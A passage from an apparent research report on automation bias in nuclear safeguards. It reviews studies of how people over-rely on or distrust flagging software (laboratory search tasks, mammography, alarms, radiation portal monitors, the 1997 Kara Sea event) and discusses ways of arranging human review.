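Participants were best at finding unmarked Ts when told that correctly identifying images without a T was the most important part of the task. They seem to have responded by searching the images without a box more carefully, and even those who failed to find a T spent longer looking. Telling participants to look out for missed Ts had little effect.

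People given a general warning about software errors found 37% of unmarked Ts, significantly more than the 26% found by people told simply to judge all images correctly. But results did not differ significantly between the three warnings in Experiment 5. Matzen and colleagues compare this with mammography research by Kunar and Watson. In that work, warning readers that relying on the software could lead them to miss a cancer had little effect, while telling them not to use its marks at all improved their performance when the marks were wrong.

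No instruction brought performance close to the 74% of Ts that unaided people found. An inspectorate should therefore expect little from a line in its training manual telling inspectors to remain vigilant.

### Participants who barely looked

The results in Experiments 3 to 5 were much worse than in Experiment 2, partly because the later participants did not need the "master" qualification. The rules for excluding careless participants may also have exaggerated the harm done by the software. The researchers removed anyone who judged fewer than 60% of the images correctly or failed several attention checks. Someone who clicked at random in Experiment 1 would score about 50% and be excluded, but someone who copied every answer from software that was 80% accurate would score 80% and remain in the results. The rules removed 21 of 58 people in Experiment 1 but only 82 of 669 in Experiment 3.

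The spread of the scores suggests that many participants just copied the software. In one condition of Experiment 4, people rejected 41% of wrong boxes on average, with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points. That is almost the largest spread possible for this average, so most people must have rejected either nearly all the wrong boxes or nearly none. The low averages therefore come partly from people who had stopped checking, and do not show how a typical careful person responds to the software.

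Inspectors have far more reason to concentrate than the participants in Matzen and colleagues' study, who were paid two dollars, and the researchers name low motivation as a major limitation. But an agency could have difficulty noticing that an inspector has stopped checking. If the detector is right about 99% of events, an inspector who accepts every result will also be right about 99% of them.

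### Cooling towers and expertise

Safeguards analysts often have to identify objects that, unlike the letter T, most people don't know. Gastelum and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with photographs of real structures. Participants looked for the curved cooling towers used at some nuclear power plants, among smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam. One version of the task had no software, and the other had simulated software that was 80% accurate.

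Compared with people who had no software, online participants, whom the researchers treated as novices, did better when the software was right and worse when it was wrong. Unlike in the T task, this was also true of false alarms. Checking inside a box doesn't help much if the viewer isn't sure what a cooling tower looks like. In the project's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues found that novices relied on the software more than experts did for the hardest images.

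The researchers also tested a small group of nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia. Correct software output improved their accuracy, and with wrong output they were no less accurate than with no software. The group was too small to rule out a moderate harm. The result suggests, plausibly, that knowing the subject protects against wrong flags, but it is weak evidence that experts won't overlook what the software misses.

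Expertise is also specific to particular facilities and equipment. An inspector who has reviewed spent-fuel ponds for ten years may be close to a novice when looking at an unfamiliar reprocessing plant or a new kind of container. Gastelum and colleagues expected experts in such situations to behave more like novices. Because results differed between its two tasks, *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (Divis, Howell and colleagues, 2022) recommends testing the effects of software in the specific setting where people will use it.

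### Advice on secret documents

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) studied professionals on a task closer to their own work. Fourteen derivative classifiers, technical specialists who decide whether documents contain classified information, judged 24 paragraphs about a weapon system. Software gave a correct suggestion for some paragraphs, an incorrect one for others and none for the rest.

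Correct suggestions made the human classifiers better at distinguishing classified from unclassified text, and wrong suggestions made them worse. Accuracy fell most, by 25% relative to having no suggestion, when machine-learning software wrongly labelled a classified paragraph as unclassified and supported the label with a score, a list of terms and highlighted text. Wrong "unclassified" suggestions from a rule-based program, which gave no such explanation, caused no significant fall.

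Stites and colleagues suggest that the classifiers treated the extra information as extra evidence. If so, a detailed explanation could make a wrong label more harmful. The evidence is limited, because the researchers divided 16 classified paragraphs among seven conditions, so each participant saw only two or three of each kind, and because the two programs also differed in other ways.

A second experiment gave seven classifiers full documents of up to 113 pages and an interactive guide to the classification rules. For classified documents, correct suggestions doubled accuracy and reduced the time needed by 42%. The effect of wrong suggestions was too uncertain to interpret, with a 95% confidence interval from an 85% fall to a 113% rise. Participants reported more confidence when they agreed with a wrong "unclassified" suggestion than when they correctly disagreed with it. If this also holds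 for safeguards analysts, asking them how sure they are will not reliably show when they have relied too much on the software.

The classifiers had little experience with the software and couldn't ask a colleague, as they could in their normal work. Overreliance might therefore be less harmful in practice. Safeguards analysts who review open-source documents can also consult others, but they will probably do so only if they already doubt something.

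### When targets are rare

Sixty per cent of the images in the T task contained a target, while in monitoring the share may be well below 1%. People miss a larger proportion of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that in the first experiment on this, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, and it has proved hard to reduce (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026).

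People who rarely see a target may miss one because they have become more reluctant to report it, or because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

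Rarity can also have the opposite effect, making people more willing to call an ambiguous object a target. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) explains that which effect occurs can depend on whether people learn after each judgement if they were right. Safeguards analysts usually learn whether a flag was justified, because they check it against the operator's records, but they seldom learn what they have missed. This makes it hard to predict from laboratory work how strongly rarity affects them.

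Flagging concentrates relevant events in one part of the data and leaves them rarer in the rest. In the earlier example of 10,000 events, about 4.5% of flagged events were relevant, compared with 0.05% of all events and about 0.0025% of unflagged events. If the prevalence effect applies, analysts should become better at recognising relevant events that are flagged and worse at recognising those that are not.

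In Experiment 2, the least accurate software left 20 Ts among the 48 images without a box, or 42%, and the most accurate left two, or about 4%. Anomalies are much rarer than 4% in the data that real monitoring software leaves unflagged, so even the hardest version of the experiment was far easier than searching that data. Although real analysts are better trained and more motivated than these participants, they could miss a larger share of the unflagged anomalies.

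Analysts who neglect unflagged events may be using their time sensibly. At two minutes per event, they would have to read these events for about 1,300 hours for each relevant one they found. If an agency thinks a missed diversion is serious enough to justify some of those hours, it has to tell its analysts so and give them the time.

### Evidence from radiologists

Breast-screening radiologists also look for rare targets where the stakes are high, and some use commercial software that marks suspicious areas on the X-ray. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from Britain's national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to judge 60 mammograms. Six weeks later they judged them again with the software's marks. The set contained 40 cancers, and the software had missed 14 of them.

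Readers found a median of 71% of those 14 cancers without the software and 39% with it. Among results from professionals, this is the closest to the Sandia result on unmarked Ts. Real software made these errors, so the effect does not depend on simulated output. Long experience of reading mammograms did not prevent it, although the readers had little experience of using AI.

The readers' eyes also paused on the image less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort. A 6% fall in the rate of pauses seems too small to explain all of them. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it.

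False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 mammograms where the software marked something harmless, readers' median accuracy rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers thought they saw cancer without the software, but only two did with it. The software's marks on that image had low scores, between 10% and 35%. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance. If so, an analyst could too easily dismiss a flagged event because it barely passed the alert threshold.

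Experience seems to protect radiologists better against false alarms than against misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine radiologists looked for bulging arteries in the brain. When the software wrongly marked a scan, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. This is consistent with the results for experts in the cooling-tower task.

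Wrong labels can mislead experts more than wrong marks do. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested category on a standard scale of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, but the result is still a reason for caution about software that proposes a conclusion, such as "declared transfer", instead of just flagging an event.

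Other studies found smaller harms or none. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students. Participants had given their own diagnosis before seeing the software's, which may have made them less likely to adopt its mistakes.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision when a wrong first opinion came from AI rather than a person. People can therefore be more sceptical of software than of colleagues. But final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

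Radiologists looking for broken bones in children also seemed to resist the software's mistakes. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), most of the radiologists disagreed with the software in 86 instances and were right in 76, including 52 where the software had missed a fracture. But this count leaves out any errors that most of the radiologists accepted, so it does not show how often they relied on the software too much.

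### Better results overall

People can rely on the software too much in individual cases and still detect more overall. Taib and colleagues deliberately chose a set in which the software missed 35% of the cancers. If it missed only 10% in practice, and readers' detection of those cancers fell by the same 32 percentage points, overall detection would fall by 3.2 points. An improvement of 3.6 points on the other 90% of cancers would make up for that.

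MASAI, a large Swedish trial, tested software at the real base rate by randomly assigning women in a public screening programme to have their mammograms read with or without it. Radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. Cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which the screening may have missed, were 12% less common in the software group, but not statistically significantly so (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, 2026).

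MASAI is better evidence about routine work than any of the laboratory studies, and it weighs against the idea that overreliance usually cancels out the benefit of software. But its design differs from a review in which analysts open only flagged events, because a radiologist read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) explains that the software sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one.

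Capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a tiny camera and a doctor reviews its pictures of the gut, is more like reviewing safeguards footage. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (2026), doctors using software missed 18 of 1,550 lesions, compared with 211 when they read the pictures conventionally. The software had flagged every lesion they found while using it. This worked very well because the software flagged nearly all the lesions. If it had failed to flag 20% of them, and the doctors had again found only flagged lesions, they would have missed at least 310, many more than in conventional reading.

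## When false alarms are believed and true alarms ignored

A detector that finds nearly every relevant event usually also raises many false alarms. If an analyst believes one, the agency may question or accuse a state that has done nothing wrong. Analysts who see many false alarms may also stop taking flags seriously and dismiss a correct one, which is known as alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. Making analysts more sceptical of flags reduces the risk that they believe a false alarm but can increase the risk that they dismiss a true one.

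### Compliance and reliance

Research on alarms distinguishes two forms of trust. Compliance means acting on a flag, and reliance means doing nothing when there is no flag. An inspector complies by investigating flagged footage and relies on the software by skipping the rest.

In principle, compliance should depend on precision, and reliance should depend on the share of unflagged events that are irrelevant. False alarms should therefore weaken compliance but hardly affect reliance, while misses should weaken only reliance.

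Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance with an alarm is independent of their reliance on its silence. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. Some monitored the gauge unaided, while others heard an alarm when software classified the reading as outside its safe range. The reading actually left that range in 40 of 80 trials. One version of the software was always right. A second caught all 40 of these failures but raised false alarms in 32 of the 40 normal trials. A third raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Participants knew which kind of error to expect, and after each trial the screen showed whether they had answered correctly.

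| Result | No software | Perfect software | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms accepted | – | – | 35% | – |
| Missed failures that participants also missed | – | – | – | 5% |
| Response time after a correct alarm (without software, on the same trials) | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

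Sensitivity (d′) measures how well people distinguish failures from normal readings. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means performance is no better than guessing.

Participants who heard many false alarms accepted about a third of them, and took four times as long to respond to correct alarms as participants with perfect software. They were also significantly worse at distinguishing failures from normal readings than participants with no software.

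False alarms also weakened reliance. This version of the software never missed a failure, so participants could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. But even before any alarm, they tracked the target worse than people with perfect software, probably because they kept checking the gauge. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) likewise found that false alarms affected both reliance and compliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the software as generally unreliable. In safeguards, this distrust could be useful if it led inspectors to review more unflagged footage, though they would need time to do so.

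Participants whose software missed most failures caught nearly all of them on their own, whereas people in the Sandia experiments overlooked many unmarked targets. But the participants who caught the failures had only one gauge to watch, knew that the software would miss some, and learned the result of every trial. An inspector reviewing a month of unflagged footage has none of these advantages, so the experiment is a poor argument for raising the alert threshold in safeguards.

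In a second experiment, accepting more false alarms to reduce misses improved performance. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), asked student pilots to perform a tracking task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. Lowering the alert threshold cut the software's misses from 10 to 4 and raised its false alarms from 10 to 16, out of 80 aircraft. Pilots complied less with the alerts, but judged conflicts more accurately and did better on the tracking task. Precision fell only from 78% to 72%, compared with 56% for the false-alarm-prone software that Dixon and colleagues used. A moderate number of false alarms may therefore be worth accepting to reduce misses, while a very large number can make the software worse than having none. Neither experiment tested precision as low as a few per cent, which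 is common when relevant events are rare.

### Alarms in air traffic control

Professionals may cope better with false alarms than students do. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft getting too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

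Those controllers were already watching the aircraft, so they could judge an alert against what they knew. A safeguards inspector who opens only flagged footage has less context and may find it harder to tell a correct flag from a false one.

Other air traffic control alarms may be less accurate. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route centres were nuisance alerts. The estimates were based partly on whether and when controllers responded, so a valid alert that a controller ignored could count as a nuisance. An agency that measures its software's precision by how often analysts act on flags would make the same mistake. When analysts ignored valid flags because of alarm fatigue, the software would look less precise than it is.

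### Radiation portal monitors

Border officers deal with false alarms every day. At many ports, trucks and containers pass between radiation detectors called portal monitors, which screen for smuggled nuclear or radioactive material. Most of their alarms come from ordinary cargo that is naturally radioactive, such as ceramics, fertiliser and granite tile. Officials call these nuisance alarms because the detector has correctly measured radiation that poses no threat.

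More than 20 million cargo containers and 100 million vehicles pass through US ports each year. *Combating Terrorism* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, put nuisance alarms at hundreds of thousands a year, a figure from GAO's 2016 review. At 300,000 a year, about one container or vehicle in 400 would set off a nuisance alarm. Alarms caused by a real bomb component would be extremely rare, so an officer could dismiss every alarm for years without making a visible mistake.

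Officers must resolve every confirmed alarm, according to the Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance of Radiation Portal* (2022). They identify the material that caused the alarm and assess whether it could be a threat, using a secondary screening area if the port has one. The cargo cannot leave until they finish.

*Norm alarm assessment safety issues in Albania* (2023) reports that officers there get used to secondary inspections with handheld equipment that give inconclusive or low-confidence results. After repeated unclear results, officers may assume that the next one is harmless too.

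The IAEA's phone app TRACE lists naturally radioactive goods and their typical radiation, so an officer can check whether the declared cargo might explain an alarm. That should speed up the work, but a smuggler could choose cargo from the same list. If a container held real tiles, for example, an officer could attribute the alarm to them even though some of the radiation came from something hidden among them.

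### What changed the number of alarms

Simply raising the threshold would reduce alarms but could also let small or shielded amounts of nuclear material go undetected. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016) describes a different approach that US officials took from 2014. The old settings were much the same everywhere and depended mainly on the total amount of radiation. The new ones depended more on the radiation's energy, and the laboratory adjusted them for each monitor and the cargo that passed through it.

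The invented readings below show why measuring the radiation's energy helps. The tiles are assumed to increase radiation equally at all energies, while the uranium is assumed to add mostly low-energy radiation.

| Cargo | Low-energy counts | High-energy counts | Total | Low ÷ high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goods | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 1.50 |
| Granite tiles | 900 | 600 | 1,500 | 1.50 |
| Uranium in ordinary goods | 750 | 400 | 1,150 | 1.88 |
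| Uranium among tiles | 1,050 | 600 | 1,650 | 1.75 |

An alarm set at a total of 1,400 would flag the harmless tiles and miss the uranium in ordinary goods. An alarm set at a ratio of 1.8 would not flag the tiles and would usually flag the uranium in ordinary goods, but it would usually miss uranium hidden among tiles. Lowering the ratio to 1.7 would flag more of the hidden uranium, but it would also raise the rate of false alarms caused by random variation in ordinary goods from about 0.3% to about 3%.

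The new settings cut alarms by an average of 78% at US seaports and 44% at US land crossings. The laboratory estimated that they eliminated more than 230,000 alarms and 57,000 hours of work a year, or about 15 minutes per alarm. It also reported that the monitors detected threats better, but gave no detection rates. The laboratory had developed the settings itself, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

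GAO's *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016) found that some busy ports still had too many alarms for officers to run the monitors remotely from a central location. Border officials later added machine-learning software to at least 60 monitors at seaports and told GAO that it reduced nuisance alarms tenfold at one port. A drop that large would give officers far more time for each remaining alarm, which would help only if the software did not also suppress alarms from dangerous material.

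New hardware was less successful. In 2016, an official analysis indicated that replacement monitors could produce up to 99% fewer nuisance alarms than the oldest models. But border officials said that the new monitors produced more nuisance alarms in tests than the existing ones, and that the agreed requirement allowed nearly twice the current rate. They estimated that each new monitor would add 30 to 40 minutes of secondary scanning a day. For the planned 216 monitors, that would total 108 to 144 hours a day.

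Border officials partly blamed the programme's delays on requirements to detect threats they considered improbable. The office buying the monitors denied this and said the border agency had approved the requirements. That office was responsible for detection, while the border agency had to staff the secondary inspections. GAO recommended that the department reassess its plan to acquire the monitors.

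Fewer alarms can also make a broken detector harder to notice. On a busy lane where granite and ceramics set off ten alarms a day, a day without any would look odd. If new software cut that to one a day, a day without alarms might seem normal even if the detector had failed. The inspector general found that US portal monitors could not alert officers in real time when the equipment failed, and that some ports' local procedures omitted the required operational checks. In January 2021, the border agency told its ports to correct their procedures.

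### The Kara Sea event

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations detected a small event, about magnitude 3.5, near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has a nuclear test site. Russia had signed the test-ban treaty the year before. Staff at the site were running weapons-related experiments that month, which Russia described as subcritical tests. These produce no self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and the treaty permits them.

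Analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency first told senior officials that the tremor came from a nuclear explosion, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported. The US government then said publicly that a "seismic event with explosive characteristics" had occurred near the test site, but that it had reached no conclusions, according to the Arms Control Association. The statement, released on 27 August, raised suspicion worldwide that Russia had broken its promise (Smith, 1997, *U.S. Formally Drops Claim Of Possible Nuclear Blast*).

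*The Washington Post*'s *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (1997) reported that an international data centre in Arlington, Virginia, had correctly placed the event at sea from the outset. The CIA had used data from the same monitoring network. Ringdal (1997), of the Norwegian institute NORSAR, wrote that seismologists there very quickly confirmed a location beneath the Kara Sea, at least 100 km from the test site. The estimated error was about 10 km, though Ringdal cautioned that the true error might differ.

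Seismologists can estimate distance from the gap between two kinds of wave. Primary (P) waves compress the rock as they travel, while the slower secondary (S) waves shake it from side to side. If the waves travel d kilometres at speeds of 8 and 4.5 km per second, the gap between their arrivals is:

gap = d ÷ 4.5 − d ÷ 8 ≈ 0.097 × d seconds

An event 80 km farther from a station therefore has a gap nearly eight seconds longer. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event as viewed from GSN* compared the gap at station KEV with the gaps from earlier nuclear tests and found that the event was at least 80 km east of the test site. Data from a second station, KBS, placed it beneath the Kara Sea.

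The waves also helped identify the source. An explosion pushes outward on the surrounding rock and produces relatively strong P waves, while the sliding rock in an earthquake usually produces stronger S waves. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fallout From a Nuclear Nonevent*, a seismologist explained that the August event had a large S wave, like earlier earthquakes in the area. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* noted that a small aftershock at the same place several hours later also suggested an earthquake.

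The evidence had gaps. ARCESS, an important station in northern Norway, provided no data, and Richards and Kim (1997) explained in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* that more distant stations could not record the high frequencies needed to identify such a small event. Ringdal also could not determine the event's depth, and a great depth would have ruled out an explosion. These gaps made it harder to prove that the event was an earthquake, but they did not affect the evidence that it was far from the test site.

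The correction still did not come until 4 November, 80 days after the event and 69 days after the public statement. The CIA announced that an outside panel had found that the event "was not nuclear" and was almost certainly unrelated to activity at the test site. The panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or a conventional explosion. The Arms Control Association criticised this caution for making the monitoring system seem less capable than it was.

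The suspicious activity at the test site probably made the wrong explanation more convincing. It justified a close look at any nearby tremor, but it could not outweigh a measured location more than 100 km away. An analyst reviewing satellite images or camera footage could make the same mistake by using a state's reputation, or another recent flag, in place of missing evidence.

### False missile warnings

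People rejected two false missile warnings because they could check them against other information. On 9 November 1979, screens at the US missile-warning headquarters showed a large Soviet attack after data from a test scenario entered the live system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, who had detected no missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused displays to show changing numbers of incoming missiles. The numbers differed between command posts, and the sensors again showed no attack. US government investigations later documented both failures.

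On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five missile launches from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the report a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to involve only five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably misled the satellite. This account of his reasoning comes mostly from interviews years later, so it is weaker evidence than the American records.

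Neither these warnings nor the Kara Sea accusation came from machine-learning software. A modern detector might fail in ways that are harder to recognise than a display of changing numbers. The cases are also famous because something unusual happened, so they cannot show how often people believe or reject false alarms, or how often they ignore true ones. An ignored true alarm may leave no record if nobody discovers the event. The cases do show that independent evidence can expose a convincing false alarm within minutes, if the person deciding has access to it and time to use it.

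### The diplomatic cost of a false accusation

The 1997 false alarm first led the United States, Norway and Finland to ask Russia for an explanation, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Nuclear Test on Novaya Zemlya*. Russia denied carrying out a test and demanded an apology from the United States. A Russian spokesman suggested that the accusations in the American press were connected with the US Senate's debate on ratifying the test-ban treaty.

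The accusation also threatened trust in the treaty. An article from the Federation of American Scientists predicted that the event would play a key role in the debate about whether anyone could verify a test ban. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Doubts about detecting small tests were among the main objections, but senators had many other reasons, so the result can't be attributed to one small earthquake.

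A false alarm does more damage when the correction is slow. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) reports that the US government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, even though the location already strongly suggested an earthquake. During that time, other governments had to decide whether to believe the accusation, and Russia could not easily prove that it had not conducted a test.

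Most safeguards questions to states are confidential, which limits the damage from a mistake but makes it hard for outsiders to count needless queries. Each one takes up officials' time, and an extra inspection can interrupt work at a plant. If an agency often asks about events that turn out to be harmless, the state may answer more slowly or stop offering voluntary cooperation. Other governments may also take the agency's next warning less seriously, which can weaken the response to a real diversion even when the analyst has recognised it.

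## Arranging the review so that analysts still search

A manager who introduces flagging software has to decide when analysts see the flags and what the screen shows with them, and make sure analysts can still work without flags. Most arrangements that help analysts catch the software's mistakes use up some of the time it saves.

### Who looks first

Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that when reviewers routinely see software output before forming their own judgement, they gradually check less of the evidence, consider fewer explanations and begin to treat the absence of a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong. The paper, presented at a conference on nuclear risk assessment in July 2026, concerns regulators who review safety studies over months. Their work is closer to safeguards analysis than work in a cockpit or an emergency ward is. The harm described is largely a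 prediction, since Stein ran no experiment, drew the evidence mainly from medicine and aviation, and acknowledged that regulators still make little use of AI in such reviews.

In the Joint Research Centre's example, a camera produces 700 events in six months and the software flags 11 of them. If looking at an event takes two minutes, one full review without software takes 23.3 hours and opening only the flagged events takes 0.4 hours, so the software can save at most about 23 hours. The table leaves out the time needed to compare relevant events with the operator's records.

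| Arrangement | Hours | Share of the saving kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software first, analyst opens only the 11 flagged events | 0.4 | 100% |
| Software first, analyst opens all 700 with the flags visible | 13.5 to 23.3 | 0 to 43% |
| Analyst reviews all 700, then sees the flags | 23.3 to 23.7 | None |
| Two analysts review all 700 independently, and a third person resolves disagreements on 10% | 49.0 | None (26 hours more than one full review) |

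The lower figure in the second row comes from German breast screening. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms that software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest, or about 43% less time on the tagged ones. Some of the tagged mammograms were probably easier to read anyway, so the tag itself may save less time than that.

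If analysts are going to look at every event, showing them the flags afterwards takes almost no extra time. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the software's output from the start, while eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each X-ray on average. But individual speeds varied so much that a study of this size could have missed a moderate difference.

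The radiologists who judged first were less influenced by the software, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable reference diagnoses, they were right 66% of the time when the software was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the software was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the other group. They changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the software's flags. An analyst who has already recorded a judgement may therefore dismiss a correct flag to avoid reconsidering that judgement.

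### When judging first helps

Kunar (2022) tested the harder case of rare targets in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. The study gave 20 people without medical training 1,000 mammograms under each of two arrangements, and a tenth of the images contained a cancer. People missed 29% of the cancers when the software's marks appeared with the image, but 21% when they judged the image before seeing any marks, with no significant increase in false alarms.

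The improvement came from images on which the software had marked the wrong place. When the software left a cancer unmarked and marked nothing else, the order made no significant difference. This case is the closest to software missing a relevant event in nuclear monitoring, so the experiment only weakly supports the idea that searching first protects against such misses.

When the software marked a cancer correctly, people who searched first were also more likely to miss it. They missed 11% of these cancers, compared with 6% when the marks were visible from the start. Suppose software correctly marks 95% of relevant events. Missing an extra 5% of those would raise the overall miss rate by 4.75 percentage points. To compensate, searching first would have to reduce misses among the remaining 5% of events by 95 percentage points, which is hardly possible. The participants were novices, but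 the results show that searching first can do more harm than good if analysts then give the flags little attention.

Kunar's participants spent about 1.3 seconds on their first look and only 0.5 seconds on their second. A manager can require more care by asking analysts to reopen every flagged event they dismissed and record why they still think it is irrelevant. With 11 flags at two minutes each, this takes at most 22 minutes.

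The German screening programme shows that professionals can use such a second look well. When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. Among 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases. Doctors later diagnosed cancer in 204 of these women, about 12% of all cancers found in the group. The median reading time was 99 seconds when the software rated a mammogram highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds when its rating was inconclusive.

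The study by Eisemann and colleagues is better evidence about routine work than Kunar's experiment, but its radiologists chose when to use the software instead of being assigned at random, and the researchers adjusted for this statistically. The software also showed its "normal" tags before anyone read the images, so radiologists formed their first judgement after seeing those tags, though before seeing any alerts. An inspectorate that wants a fully independent first look should hide both the tags and the alerts until analysts have finished it.

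The system should also show the flags automatically. Kunar had people search images for cancer and let them choose, after their first judgement, whether to see the software's marks. They chose to see them for only 34% of images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared from the start, although they also raised fewer false alarms.

### Two independent reviews

A second analyst can find what the first overlooked. If each recognises 80% of relevant events and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 4%. In practice they will miss more, because an event hidden by steam or poor light is hard for both to see. Seeing the same flags can make their mistakes even more alike. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag. At least one analyst should therefore work without seeing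 the flags or the other's conclusions.

Software can also replace one of the two reviewers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which one radiologist plus software found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. For an agency that already reviews everything twice, this arrangement would roughly halve the hours and still leave a person looking at every event. But safeguards software has hardly any confirmed diversions to learn from, whereas cancer software can learn from many confirmed cancers. The Swedish result is therefore a good reason to test the arrangement in safeguards, but it isn't enough to assume that it will work there.

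Whoever resolves disagreements can also discard correct flags. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists discussed each mammogram flagged by the software or by either of two readers, then decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they called back 4.6% of women flagged only by the software and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet among the women who came back, 22% of those flagged only by the software had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Per 1,000 flags of each kind, the software's flags led to about 46 callbacks and 10 cancers found, and a single radiologist's led to about 142 callbacks and 5 cancers found.

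The radiologists may have trusted a colleague more than the software, or the software may have flagged signs that people find harder to see. In either case, an agency can easily reduce the risk of bias by not telling the third person who or what flagged an event. That person should also see the evidence before reading either side's reasons.

### What the screen shows

A box around a suspected flask makes a false alarm quick to dismiss, but it also gives the analyst a reason to stop looking at the rest of the picture. The software could instead flag a short stretch of footage and leave the analyst to find the flask. If the flask appears in only six pictures, the extra search should take little time. This approach suits analysts who know the facility. A box may be more useful when the equipment is unfamiliar. Gastelum and colleagues recommend tailoring the software's output to users' experience.

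A score gives the analyst more information than a simple flag, but when both are shown, the flag may still influence the analyst more. Fogliato and colleagues showed radiologists the software's confidence in every finding as a percentage and added a red triangle at 60% or above. The table shows how often the radiologists reported findings just below and just above that threshold.

| Software's confidence | Radiologists who saw the output first | Radiologists who judged first |
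|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, red triangle | 48% | 40% |

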